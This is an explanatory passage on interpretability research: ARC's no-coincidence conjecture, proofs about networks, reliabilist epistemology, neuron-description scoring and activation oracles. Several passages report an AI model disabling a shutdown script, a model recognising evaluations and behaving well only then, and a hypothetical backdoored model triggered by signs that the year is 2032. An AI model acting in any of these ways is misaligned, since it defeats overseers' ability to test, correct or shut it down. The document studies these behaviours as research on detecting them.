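A formal statement can also fail to capture the intended idea. *A computational no-coincidence principle* describes ARC's first attempt to state precisely its belief that surprising behaviour always has an explanation. This version conjectured that some fast verifier could use written explanations to recognise all circuits that output 1 on every input, while rejecting 99 percent of random circuits whatever explanation came with them. But a verifier could do this without any explanation by running the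 circuit on a few random inputs and accepting if every output was 1. A circuit that behaves like a random function would fail at least one of ten such tests more than 99.9 percent of the time. A Lean proof of this version would have passed the kernel but shown nothing about explanations.

People have to make the same kind of judgement about counterexamples. ARC had hoped to replace the undefined word "mechanistic" with a formal test that sums an estimator's squared error over larger and larger budgets. For sampling, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/N, so the total grows without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator could always keep the total finite.

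Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (2026) that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the conjecture. Lean confirmed that the counterexample was valid, but ARC's researchers still had to study whether it only exploited a loophole in the wording. They concluded that the obstacle was fundamental and that the matching sampling principle survived. Even if the conjecture had been true, the test would not have captured exactly what makes a method mechanistic, because quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which spread their sample points evenly, often pass it without being mechanistic.

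### Proofs about neural networks

A trained network is a fixed program, so researchers can prove theorems about it too. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and colleagues did so in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), with ARC's support. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to find the largest number in a short list. They then built 102 computer-assisted proof strategies and compared them by proof length and by the model accuracy each one guaranteed. Gross and Agrawal later worked on the proofs for the 123 libraries.

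The longest proof runs the network on every possible list and counts the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy but is practical only for tiny tasks. There are about 17 million (64⁴) lists of four numbers between 0 and 63, but about 10¹⁸⁰ lists of 100 such numbers. The shortest proof requires no computation, but it shows only that the network's accuracy is at least 0 percent, which is true of every network.

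The proofs between these extremes use knowledge of how the network works. Roughly, the network gives most weight to the largest number in the list and copies that number to the output. A proof that establishes how the weights behave can group many lists together and check only the worst case in each group. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of how the network works, and that a more faithful account of the mechanism gave tighter guarantees. But the best available guarantee got weaker as the proofs got shorter.

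ARC takes this weakening as a sign of what would happen with large networks. A network's real weights never exactly match a simple account of its mechanism, and the mismatches leave error terms. A proof has to allow for the worst case of each error term unless it can rule that case out. Suppose a neuron adds up 10,000 stray contributions, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are unrelated, the total will typically be about 1 in size. But a proof that can't rule out all the signs being the same has to allow for a total of 100. The next layer then starts from this inflated range and adds its own errors.

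ARC gives an example from an image-recognition network, in which a neuron that detects curves gets its input from a simpler curve detector in an earlier layer. A researcher who sees the connection would normally conclude that the earlier detector drives the later one. A proof would also have to rule out an "anti-curve detector" elsewhere in the network that cancels the signal, and it is generally hard to prove that structure is absent.

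Gabriel Wu, then visiting ARC, wrote a heuristic explanation of the same list-reading model. The explanation roughly followed one of the proofs, but Wu estimated the error terms instead of bounding them. The resulting accuracy estimates were much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proven bounds were. But unlike a proven lower bound, an estimate can be too high.

Ruling out catastrophes would require extremely tight bounds. A proof that a model behaves acceptably on at least 99 percent of inputs would be impressive, but it would still allow ten million failures a day at a billion queries a day. If the aim is to show that fewer than one input in a trillion leads to catastrophe, an error term that is harmless in a proof about accuracy can make the guarantee worthless.

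Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a program-testing library with about a million users, doubts that better tools will solve this. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he said that even a small model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. He added that proofs often treat a network's numbers as exact, although computers round them at every step. A theorem about the exact version may not hold for the program that runs.

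AI systems have since written proofs on a scale that would have seemed unrealistic in 2024, so length is less of an obstacle than it was. But a proof about software can follow the parts programmers built it from, each with a definite function, while a network trained by gradient descent has no such design to follow. A longer proof also doesn't help if the best provable bound is too loose.

Hatfield-Dodds's other main objection is to proposals in which a verifier would prove that an AI system meets a formal safety requirement, given a formal model of the world. Somebody would still have to show that the model is accurate, which may be as hard as the original problem. His example is a proposal to make DNA-synthesis machines prove that each sequence is harmless to people. He thinks this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He supports formal verification as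 one method among several, and would rather people ask directly what could go wrong and why.

His objection applies less to ARC's estimate, which concerns only how often the catastrophe detector outputs 1. A theorem about that frequency would not require a model of the world, but it also would not show that the detector is accurate.

### A weaker certificate

Some mathematical statements seem certain even though nobody expects a proof. Aaronson, a complexity theorist, gives several examples in *The Trevisan Award and the Decimal Digits of Powers of 2*, including the physicist Freeman Dyson's conjecture that reversing the digits of a power of 2 never produces a power of 5. Powers of 5 are so sparse among large numbers that a match would be an extraordinary coincidence. Aaronson observes that the lack of any reason for an exception makes such statements look true, but also makes them look hopeless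 to prove, because there is no mechanism for a proof to describe.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a general principle behind this kind of confidence, which is that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason, though the reason need not be a proof. If 11 percent of the digits of pi were 3s, Gowers would expect that someone could point out something that made the excess unsurprising. ARC's belief that neural networks have explanations rests on the same idea, and in 2023 it formulated a precise version, the computational no-coincidence conjecture.

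The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which different inputs always give different outputs. Let C be such a circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. It has the property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. ARC conjectures that there is a verifier V, which reads a circuit C and a string of advice π, such that:

- if C has the property P, there is some π that makes V accept
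- for 99 percent of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept

V's running time and the length of π must both be polynomial, meaning they grow no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size.

The property is a coincidence on an enormous scale. The inputs ending in n zeros have 2n other bits, so there are 2²ⁿ of them. If the circuit behaves like a random rearrangement of its inputs, each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing an output that ends in n zeros. The expected number of hits is therefore 2²ⁿ × 2⁻ⁿ = 2ⁿ. Treating the inputs as roughly independent, the chance of no hits at all is

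(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

When n is 20, about 1.1 trillion inputs qualify, and each has about a one-in-a-million chance of a hit. A random circuit should therefore have about a million hits, and its chance of having none is about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁵⁰⁰⁰. The random circuits ARC suggests for this size have 8,000 gates, and there are fewer than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to build one, so we shouldn't expect even one of them to have the property by chance.

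Some circuits do have the property, however. A circuit that flips every bit has it for an obvious reason, since it turns an input ending in zeros into an output ending in ones. The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has some reason of this sort, and that advice of reasonable length can convey that reason to V.

The choice of random circuits matters as much as the choice of property. If ARC had built the circuits only from Toffoli gates, which flip one bit when two others are both 1, an input of all zeros would pass through unchanged. No circuit would then have the property, and a verifier that rejected everything would satisfy the conjecture. ARC's suggested distribution avoids this problem by drawing each gate from all 40,320 reversible functions on three bits.

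### What acceptance would show

V can accept some circuits that lack the property, so its acceptance is much weaker evidence than a kernel's. Suppose someone draws a circuit at random and finds advice that V accepts. Up to 1 percent of random circuits can pass, but the share that have the property is almost certainly far smaller. If the full 1 percent passed, this circuit would almost certainly lack the property. Acceptance would show only that the circuit has some unusual feature that might give it the property.

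ARC describes a circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n without any visible pattern. The first n bits then have no effect on whether there is a hit, so only 2ⁿ different cases remain. Each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of a hit, so the expected number of hits is one, and the chance of no hits is now about 1/e, or 37 percent. V has to accept the circuits of this kind that have the property, and since it may be unable to distinguish them from the rest, it will probably accept the others too. It would then be wrong about 63 percent of the time when it accepts circuits like these.

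The conjecture would be much bolder if V had to reject every circuit that lacks P. One input that produces a hit is a short certificate that a circuit lacks P, but nobody knows of short certificates that work for every circuit that has P. If they existed, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, which roughly means that whenever a "yes" answer to a type of question has a short certificate, a "no" answer has one too. Most complexity theorists think the two classes are not equal, and so do the ARC researchers who replied to comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*. They think the 99 percent version is different because V only has to detect that a circuit doesn't look random. For example, V could accept any circuit with an odd mixture of gates without investigating further.

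ARC's argument about NP and coNP contains a slip that a proof checker would catch. In a footnote, ARC converts an ordinary circuit into a reversible one and says that the new circuit has the property exactly when the old one outputs 1 on some input. Under this construction, the new circuit has the property exactly when the old one never outputs 1. With that correction, the argument works as ARC intended.

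A verifier of this kind would not be enough to clear a particular network for release. The 99 percent figure applies to circuits drawn at random, whereas training selects networks for how they behave. An adversary could also deliberately choose a circuit from the other 1 percent. The conjecture matters to ARC mainly as a test of whether explanations exist, meaning whether very surprising behaviour always comes with evidence that a fast program can check. ARC has said that it might change its research direction if the conjecture is false.

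The conjecture was still open in early December 2026. If NP and coNP were equal, a verifier that made no mistakes would exist and the conjecture would be true. An unconditional disproof would therefore show that NP and coNP differ, and so that P ≠ NP, which would be a major result. Someone might still disprove the conjecture by assuming an unproven but widely accepted statement about computational difficulty. ARC suspects that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can't settle it, because they probably can't rule out that some circuit has the property by chance.

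The evidence so far is thin. ARC looked at small random circuits with the property and found that the reason was obvious each time, but this is little evidence about large ones. A simpler version of the conjecture, about the number of triangles in random graphs, turned out to be true for reasons ARC considered uninteresting. An ARC researcher with a doctorate in theoretical computer science wrote that many people in the field think the conjecture is false.

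Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, took a step towards a version of the conjecture for neural networks. The coincidence is outrageous only if a random network's outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, so they worked out when this happens. In very wide, deep networks, it depends on whether the activation function, which each neuron applies to its total input, is nonlinear and has an average of zero over inputs drawn from a standard bell curve.

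The common function ReLU fails this test because its output is never negative, so its average is positive. As a ReLU network gets deeper, its outputs on different inputs become more alike. Subtracting a constant of about 0.4 from ReLU fixes the problem. For these networks, Dunbar and Aaronson propose a new rare property, that no input in a given set makes all the outputs negative. They are agnostic about whether the conjecture is true. Their result provides a baseline for judging what counts as surprising, but it concerns random networks, and they leave trained ones for later work.

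### Compression as a certificate

Neyman proposes making π a shorter program that rebuilds the parameters θ, which would give the estimator something to check. The proposal assumes that any structure that matters to an estimate should also allow a shorter description of the network.

A successful check also shows how unusual the network is, even if nobody understands the program. There are far fewer short programs than long parameter lists, and each program can rebuild at most one list. So fewer than 1 in 128 lists of a given length can be rebuilt by a program at least 8 bits shorter than the list, and fewer than 1 in 10²⁹ by a program at least 100 bits shorter.

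The same counting argument gives a candidate for V. It accepts a circuit if π is a program that rebuilds the circuit's description within a time limit and is at least 8 bits shorter than that description. If all descriptions are equally likely, V rejects more than 99 percent of random circuits. The other condition, that every circuit with the property P has such a program, is harder to meet.

If circuits with the property are extremely rare, each one has a short description, but unpacking that description may take too long. Suppose all the circuits with the property are listed and numbered. This list is short compared with the list of all circuits, so a circuit's position on it takes fewer bits to write down than the circuit itself. But a program given only the position would have to rebuild the list by testing one circuit after another, which would take far longer than V's time limit allows.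 The candidate works only if each circuit with the property has a short description that is also quick to unpack.

For trained networks, the check still can't rule out missing structure. A shorter program that rebuilt the network quickly would prove that π had missed something, but no known short certificate would show in general that nothing is missing. The missing structure could also be very small. In a network described by trillions of bits, a link between three rare conditions might shorten the best program by only a few hundred bits, and a program that left it out would still pass the check.

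## The view that an explanation earns trust by predicting correctly

Someone who can't follow an explanation and has no certificate for it can still use it to make predictions and count how many come true. Philosophers have tried to work out when a track record of predictions justifies belief in an explanation, and interpretability researchers already use such track records to grade machine-written descriptions of neurons.

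### Opacity and reliability

The underlying problem is usually called epistemic opacity, a name given by the philosopher Paul Humphreys. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), he calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't know everything in it that bears on whether its result is justified. The process is essentially opaque if human limits prevent the person from ever knowing all of this. His main example is computer simulation, which runs through far too many steps for anyone to check. An explanation containing billions of claims would be essentially opaque to people, and so would the calculation that an estimator performs with it.

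Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, argue that people can be justified in believing the result of an opaque process. They borrow Tymoczko's idea of surveying a proof, but deny that anyone has to survey a computation before trusting it. Their argument builds on process reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces mostly true beliefs. In Goldman's example, a good cup of espresso makes another good cup likely tomorrow if it came from a reliable machine, but not if a bad machine made it by luck.

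Durán and Formanek call their version computational reliabilism. It holds that a researcher is justified in believing the result of a simulation if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time. Goldman's theory doesn't require the believer to show that the process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek want researchers to have reasons for thinking it is. They name four sources of these reasons. The first, verification and validation, checks that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements. The second, robustness analysis, looks for results on which differently built models agree. The other two are how well the same techniques have worked before and the judgement of experts, which Durán and Formanek consider weak evidence on its own.

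One of Durán and Formanek's examples is a pair of simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy. The first simulated individual people, and the second simulated whole populations linked by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although the second predicted that 5 to 10 percent more people would catch the disease. Durán and Formanek take the agreement as a good reason to believe the predicted timing.

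Each of these methods needs its own support. For instance, comparing a simulation with measurements helps only if the measurements are reliable. Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where this chain of reliable processes ends. Durán (2025) has since extended the account from simulations to machine learning.

### When one error outweighs the record

The main objection also comes from Humphreys, who argued in a 2020 talk that a single error can be bad enough to make a process unreliable, however rarely it errs. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) illustrates this with the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Part of its guidance software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked properly. The software stored a number representing the rocket's horizontal velocity in a format that can't hold anything above 32,767, and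 Ariane 5's flight path produced a larger number. If reliability is judged by the share of successes, the software was still reliable after the crash.

The catastrophes that ARC wants to estimate are errors of this kind, since they would barely affect an average. Durán accepts that the objection is serious and proposes several rules in response. If someone reruns the program under similar conditions and the error doesn't recur, it may have been bad luck, and users can keep trusting the program. If it does recur, the fault is probably systematic. Users should suspend their trust when conditions change, as they should with a face-recognition program once people start wearing masks. They should also switch to a better way of judging reliability when one becomes available.

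Sometimes everyone has overlooked something that matters. Durán gives the example of a program that wrongly flagged a patient as drug-seeking because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. He proposes that the people who rely on a program debate its results and check the critical ones, which he calls "a partial return to a human-centric epistemology".

Most of these rules help only after somebody has noticed an error, which could be too late to prevent a catastrophe. An anonymous reviewer pointed out to Durán that rerunning a program isn't always possible or sensible, citing Ariane 5. Durán replied that such cases need a better test of reliability, which for Ariane 5 would be one that covers larger numbers. But someone would have to think of that test before the launch.

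Other critics doubt that reliability seen from outside is enough. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, raises three challenges to the theory, including that a device's internal features may be indispensable to its reliability. Smart, James and colleagues argue that some uses of a model need a moral justification, which reliability can't supply, and that in those cases people must build robust procedures around the model's outputs.

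### Grading a description of a neuron

Automated interpretability relies on records of correct predictions every day. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the usual method and applied it to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. For each word or fragment of a word that the model reads, a neuron outputs a number called its activation. The method has three steps:

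1. An explainer model, here GPT-4, reads passages of text alongside the neuron's activations and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. A simulator model reads the description and a piece of text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each word without seeing the real values.
3. A program compares the predictions with the real activations and gives the description a score.

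The score is based on the correlation between the two sets of numbers. It is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and around 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose a neuron's activations on six words are 0, 0, 9, 0, 8 and 0, where the first word is "1999" and the two that activate the neuron are "2031" and "2044". Given the description "years after 2030", a simulator might predict 0, 0, 10, 0, 10 and 0, which scores 0.997. The description "the year 2031" is too narrow, so the simulator would miss "2044" and the score would fall to 0.69. The description "years" is too broad. The simulator would also predict 10 for "1999", and the score would be 0.71.

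Most descriptions of GPT-2's neurons scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had a description that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI found most of those neurons not very interesting. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its descriptions, and when a more capable model wrote the descriptions. But GPT-4's descriptions were still worse than people's, and the method worked less well on larger networks.

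Neurons are hard to explain partly because many respond to several unrelated things, and some may represent ideas that people have no words for. Researchers therefore often describe features instead, which are combinations of neurons chosen so that each combination represents one thing. They may also have the explainer write several descriptions and keep the highest-scoring one, although this favours misleading descriptions that happen to score well.

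### Asking questions about activations

Newer systems answer questions about a network's activations directly. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models, which they call oracles, to do this. They run the network under study on some text and copy its activations from one of the middle layers. They then scale these activations, add them to the oracle's own at marked places in its prompt, and ask a question in ordinary language. They trained the oracle on about a million examples. In some, it answered questions about a network's instructions or the text that network was reading. In others, it predicted the words just before or after those the activations came from.

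The tests used networks that researchers had trained to conceal information. In one, the network gives hints about a secret word but never outputs it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, against 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability tool. In another, the network follows instructions hidden in coded text, and the oracle identified them 59 percent of the time, against 52 percent. When asked what a network had learned about fictional people, oracles for open models answered correctly about 14 percent of the time, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 did so 35 percent of the time.

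The oracle did better than earlier tools, but in most of these tests it was wrong more often than right. Karvonen and colleagues note that it answers even when its confidence is low, because nobody trained it to express uncertainty.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to make the answers more specific and accurate. In earlier tests, an oracle could work out the original text from the activations and answer from the text alone. Its correct answers would then be weak evidence of what the network was computing. Bauer and colleagues had a language model split another model's written reasoning into two parts and write questions about the second part. The questions had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. With this and other changes, the oracle's score on a new set of tests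 rose from 0.244 to 0.435, on a scale where 0 is chance.

They also found a simple way to filter out wrong answers. On the secret-word game, an oracle's unfiltered answers were right 46.6 percent of the time. They then asked each question ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. The filter kept answers to 19.4 percent of the questions, and 94.3 percent of those answers were correct. It removes guesses that vary between attempts, but it would not catch a mistake that the oracle makes every time.

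An oracle's record of correct predictions also depends on how researchers score its answers. On a test for sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, the original oracle was right only half the time because it nearly always answered "No". But its preference for "No" was weaker when the right answer was "Yes". Comparing the strength of that preference in a sycophantic case and a non-sycophantic one identified the sycophantic case 83 percent of the time.

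Bauer and colleagues place their work in a wider effort to train models that translate a network's internals into words. One example is Predictive Concept Decoders, which reduce the activations to a short list of concepts and then answer questions from that list. Another is Natural Language Autoencoders, in which one model describes an activation in words and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Bauer and colleagues expect autoencoders to provide a better way to train oracles, but say that current oracles still hallucinate often.

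### Changing the network instead of observing it

A high score shows that a description predicts when a neuron is active. OpenAI warned that even a high-scoring description could do very badly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because it only describes a correlation. The description also leaves out what the neuron does to the rest of the network. Two neurons that respond to full stops would get the same description and score, even if one causes the next word to start with a capital letter and the other helps count sentences.

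Researchers can tell the two apart by intervening. They run the network on a text, overwrite the neuron's activation with another number, such as zero, and see how the output changes. If the network then stops predicting a capital letter after a full stop, the neuron probably helped cause the capitals. Bills and colleagues also experimented with using such interventions to score descriptions, which they called ablation scoring.

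This is a stronger test because it can separate a cause from something that merely happens at the same time. Suppose two neurons are active on every full stop in the test texts, but later layers use only one of them. The description "full stops" would score equally well for both, however many such texts the researchers used. Setting each neuron to zero in turn would show which one the later layers use.

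Interventions can also put a network into states that no available input produces. In Hilton's 2032 model, testers who forced the three detail-checking neurons to be active together could see the bad behaviour without writing a convincing newspaper from the future. But they would have to know which three neurons to force, and if the network had as many neurons as GPT-2, there would be nearly 5 × 10¹⁵ possible sets of three.

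An intervention can mislead too. Setting a neuron to zero may change nothing because another part of the network does the same job. It may also create a combination of activations that never occurs in normal use, so the result is weak evidence about normal behaviour. Researchers who use Activation Oracles largely give up this kind of test. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that a system that only answers questions doesn't let researchers examine a mechanism and test it with targeted interventions.

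### A statistical guarantee for descriptions

The scores come from a limited sample. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how far a score could be from its true value. They studied methods that label neurons in image-recognition networks by choosing from a fixed list of concepts, such as "cat". Researchers measure how well each concept matches the neuron on a set of images, called the probing dataset, and choose the best match. The simplest score is the share of images in which the neuron is active and the concept is present, or the neuron is inactive and the concept is absent.

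Take a list of |C| concepts and a probing dataset of n images. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured agreement for every concept on the list is within r of its true value, where

r = √(ln(2|C|/δ) / 2n)

The chosen concept's true agreement is then at most 2r below that of the best concept on the list. With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and 95 percent confidence, r is about 0.023, so the gap is at most about 4.6 percentage points. For the guarantee to hold for 307,200 neurons at once, r only has to rise to about 0.034.

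The guarantee holds when the list of concepts is finite and the images are independent random draws from the distribution researchers care about. Even then, the best concept on the list may be a poor description. In one simulation by Yan and colleagues, a neuron is active on 5 percent of images and a concept is present in 0.1 percent. The two agree on 95 percent of images, mainly because the neuron is usually inactive and the concept is usually absent. But the concept is present in fewer than 2 percent of the images that activate the neuron.

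Researchers can avoid this by using precision, which is the share of activating images that contain the concept. The theory covers precision too, but only the activating images count towards the sample. In this example, that would leave about 500 of the 10,000 images and raise r to about 0.10.

Yan and colleagues also ask whether a different set of images would have led to a different label. They create 100 new datasets by drawing images from the original one at random, with repeats allowed, and label the neuron using each. They collect labels, starting with the most common, until these account for at least 95 of the 100 results. A second theorem gives a minimum probability that this collection includes the right concept. It assumes that the right concept is on the original list and that its true match with the neuron is stronger than every other concept's by some margin.

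This second guarantee is less reliable. The theorem and its proof give different formulas for the probability. The proof also treats the 100 results as independent, although all come from the same original images. If those images are unrepresentative, most of the 100 datasets could lead to the same wrong label.

Both guarantees leave out much of what a safety estimate would need. Yan and colleagues describe a chest X-ray model with a neuron labeled as a detector of cloudy lungs that responds instead to one hospital's markings. If the markings and cloudy lungs nearly always appear together in the probing dataset, the wrong label will score well, and adding more X-rays from the same source won't help. The guarantees don't cover X-rays from another hospital, where the label might fail. Nor do they cover how the neuron affects the diagnosis, or what happens when several neurons act together.

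A better search for descriptions has the same limits. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) describes neurons in vision networks with logical combinations of concepts, such as "(cat or car) and white". Earlier methods searched only the most promising combinations and could miss the best one. La Rosa and Gilpin's algorithm is guaranteed to find it, given some assumptions about the form of the combination. They found that when concepts overlapped, 10 to 40 percent of the explanations from earlier methods weren't the best available. But the best combination is still only the closest match to the neuron's activity on the probing dataset.

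### Whether to infer unseen behaviour from seen behaviour

All these methods use a network's behaviour in tests to predict its behaviour elsewhere. ARC's working rule for mechanistic estimates forbids this step, so even much higher scores would not resolve the disagreement.

Reliabilists can reply that nobody could do science without trusting methods for their track records. People trust thermometers, computers and weather models because these have worked before, and Durán and Formanek argue that requiring researchers to survey every step would leave them unable to believe their own simulations. Refusing to infer from past results can also lead to strange conclusions, as with Neyman's estimator, which is given 100 outputs of 1 and must still report a mean close to 0. Track records are also available now, whereas mechanistic estimates for trained networks of practical size are not.

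ARC's reason for the rule is that a network may behave differently when it matters. The 2032 model would have a perfect record until someone showed it a convincing sign that the year was 2032, whereas an espresso machine makes the same coffee whether or not anyone is inspecting it. ARC considers a long record on ordinary inputs weak evidence about such a case, and it may be even weaker evidence about events too rare to appear in the record.

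However, the rule applies to the estimator G, not to the developers who decide whether to trust it. Without a proof that E and G work, developers would have to judge them by their past accuracy, which is computational reliabilism applied to the estimator instead of the network. ARC could argue that past accuracy is better evidence about the estimator than about the network, because training has shaped the network to look good in tests but hasn't shaped G. That argument is less convincing for E if developers choose or train E for that same accuracy.

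## The view that people must still understand some parts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a source that gives answers without reasons an oracle. People can believe an oracle because it has been right before, or because they know something about its origins. A developer who trusts an explanation only for its record of correct predictions treats it as an oracle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that researchers who study a network's internals should believe a claim because of what the explanation for it contains. That requires someone who can follow the explanation.

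Supporters of this view argue that there is something in a network for people to understand. A network that does well on new inputs must have picked up regularities in its training data, and its internal computation is already an explanation of its output, which researchers can try to extract. An extracted explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate results match the network's activations at every layer. Matching only the final outputs is not enough, since two programs can sort a list correctly by different methods. But a computer could compare the activations without a person reading them, so faithfulness alone does not show that people must understand the explanation.

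The case for a human reader depends on which concepts the network uses. Some will be familiar to people, and others will be new but learnable with effort. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept alien if it affects the network's behaviour but people couldn't understand it under any translation. If much of what matters in a network depends on alien concepts, interpretability research can't reach its goal. The research therefore relies on a conjecture that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence within some "explanatory complexity class". In its weak form, they can understand most of the important behaviour. Both forms assume people have plenty of time, concise explanations, and aids to memory and thought.

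This conjecture is based on the universality of computers. Any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory, and perhaps a mind above some threshold can likewise understand any other mind in its class. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument for this and don't define the class. They claim only that if the weak form is false, researchers in the field should consider working on something else. The analogy is also incomplete, because a person with enough paper could do all of a network's arithmetic without understanding any of it. And being able to understand a network given enough time doesn't help a developer who has to decide about a release this year.

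ARC's plan doesn't need the conjecture to be true, because its algorithm never translates a network's concepts into human terms, so alien concepts wouldn't be an obstacle. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi have another reason to want it to be true. They expect that as AI systems take over more of science, people will end up living in a world built on knowledge that no person has, unless interpretability can pass that knowledge on.

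### What a reader can do that a score can't

A score measures only what somebody has chosen to measure. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on its 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. When researchers weakened the internal signal associated with this recognition, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8 percent of cases. The original score was accurate for those tests, but somebody had to suspect that the tests were measuring the wrong thing.

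Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated a model that seemed to resist being switched off. The model was solving maths problems, and its instructions warned that the computer would shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to make clear that shutdown came first, the model complied every time. The number of disabled scripts would have been the same whether the model was confused or determined to survive, but someone who read its reasoning could tell the difference and predict how it would respond to a prompt nobody had tried.

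ARC's estimator is also supposed to handle new cases, but only after somebody has stated the question formally. Christiano discussed the example of a chess program in the comments on *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026). A good explanation of the program might let developers extract the rules of chess if they had a precise question to which the rules were the answer, but it would not let them explain the rules to a person. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar point about compression. A zip file is shorter than the original, but it doesn't help anyone understand the contents better. This matters for ARC because its best guess is that π should be a kind of compressed description.

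### Doubts about full understanding

The team that investigated the shutdown case, led by Nanda, no longer aims to understand whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives two reasons for the change. The team was disappointed by how little progress anyone had made towards fully reverse-engineering networks. Most existing techniques struggle with the behaviour that now matters most, which involves large models, complicated environments and long chains of reasoning. The team now picks a task that would show real progress towards safety, tries the simplest methods first, and builds new ones only if those fail.

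The team's experience with sparse autoencoders contributed to the change. These tools break a network's activations into features, in the hope that people can interpret each one. The team had expected classifiers built on such features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Nanda called for "a portfolio of different things" that each add some confidence that a system is safe. He thinks models are too complex and messy for interpretability to guarantee that one isn't deceptive.

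*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that mechanistic interpretability has failed to provide insight into AI behaviour because it started from a flawed assumption. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more optimistic, writing in the same year that he expected something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years.

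Neither Nanda nor ARC expects people to understand everything. Nanda wants people to understand what they can and accepts that this will be partial, while ARC aims for a complete explanation without requiring that people be able to read it. ARC's approach still requires people to design the estimator and the score that guides the search, choose the inputs, and define what counts as a catastrophe. For each of these tasks, developers need to know whether they could safely leave the understanding to a machine.

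### The rules inside the estimator

G is the easiest part to read, at least while people write it. It relies on general rules, such as treating two quantities as independent, or a distribution as a bell curve, unless π gives a reason not to. ARC's Michael Winer uses a problem about whole numbers to show the assumptions behind such rules. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. So 6, which is 2 × 3, scores +1, and 8, which is 2 × 2 × 2, scores −1. The task is to estimate the average score of all numbers up to 2³⁰, or about a billion.

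Suppose there is time to examine 1,000 numbers, and 520 of them score +1. A sampler would report (520 − 480)/1,000, or 0.04. Winer's mechanistic estimator assumes that the two scores are equally common overall and that knowing one number's score doesn't help predict another's. It therefore estimates an average of zero for the unexamined numbers and reports 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004, for the whole set. If the assumptions are right, the true average is probably around 0.00003 in size, so the mechanistic answer is far closer.

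Mathematicians have proved the first assumption, but they had not proved the second when Winer wrote. He noted that the second would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. Strictly, the hypothesis implies only that the total of the scores stays about as small as it would if the scores were independent, but that is enough for this estimate.

A number theorist can judge these two assumptions because they are few and concern something familiar. In a trained network, G might apply the same rules billions of times, and nobody could judge each use. People can still learn what the rules are and when they tend to fail. ARC expects them to fail sometimes and relies on π to supply the exceptions. A developer who has read G therefore knows its default assumptions, but not whether π lists all the exceptions.

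People also have to judge whether G is mechanistic, because no program can apply a test that nobody has written down. Besides ARC's working rule about unobserved behaviour, Winer offers a looser idea of breaking a frightening object into pieces that can't conspire. Studying one neuron at a time would not achieve this, because deception depends on how neurons interact. The pieces have to be independent of one another as well as simple. Many of ARC's algorithms add up terms that are uncorrelated in a subjective sense, meaning that a clever gambler with limited computing time would not change a bet on one term after learning another.

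ARC's researchers now decide whether an algorithm meets this standard by studying it. They can do this for a method such as cumulant propagation, which takes a few paragraphs to describe. It may become harder as AI systems do more of the design work, and ARC is hiring an engineer to automate as much of its research as possible.

### Inputs from the real world

In Hilton's formal version of the problem, the distribution of inputs is given. For a language model, this would be the distribution of text that users will send, and nobody has a formula for that.

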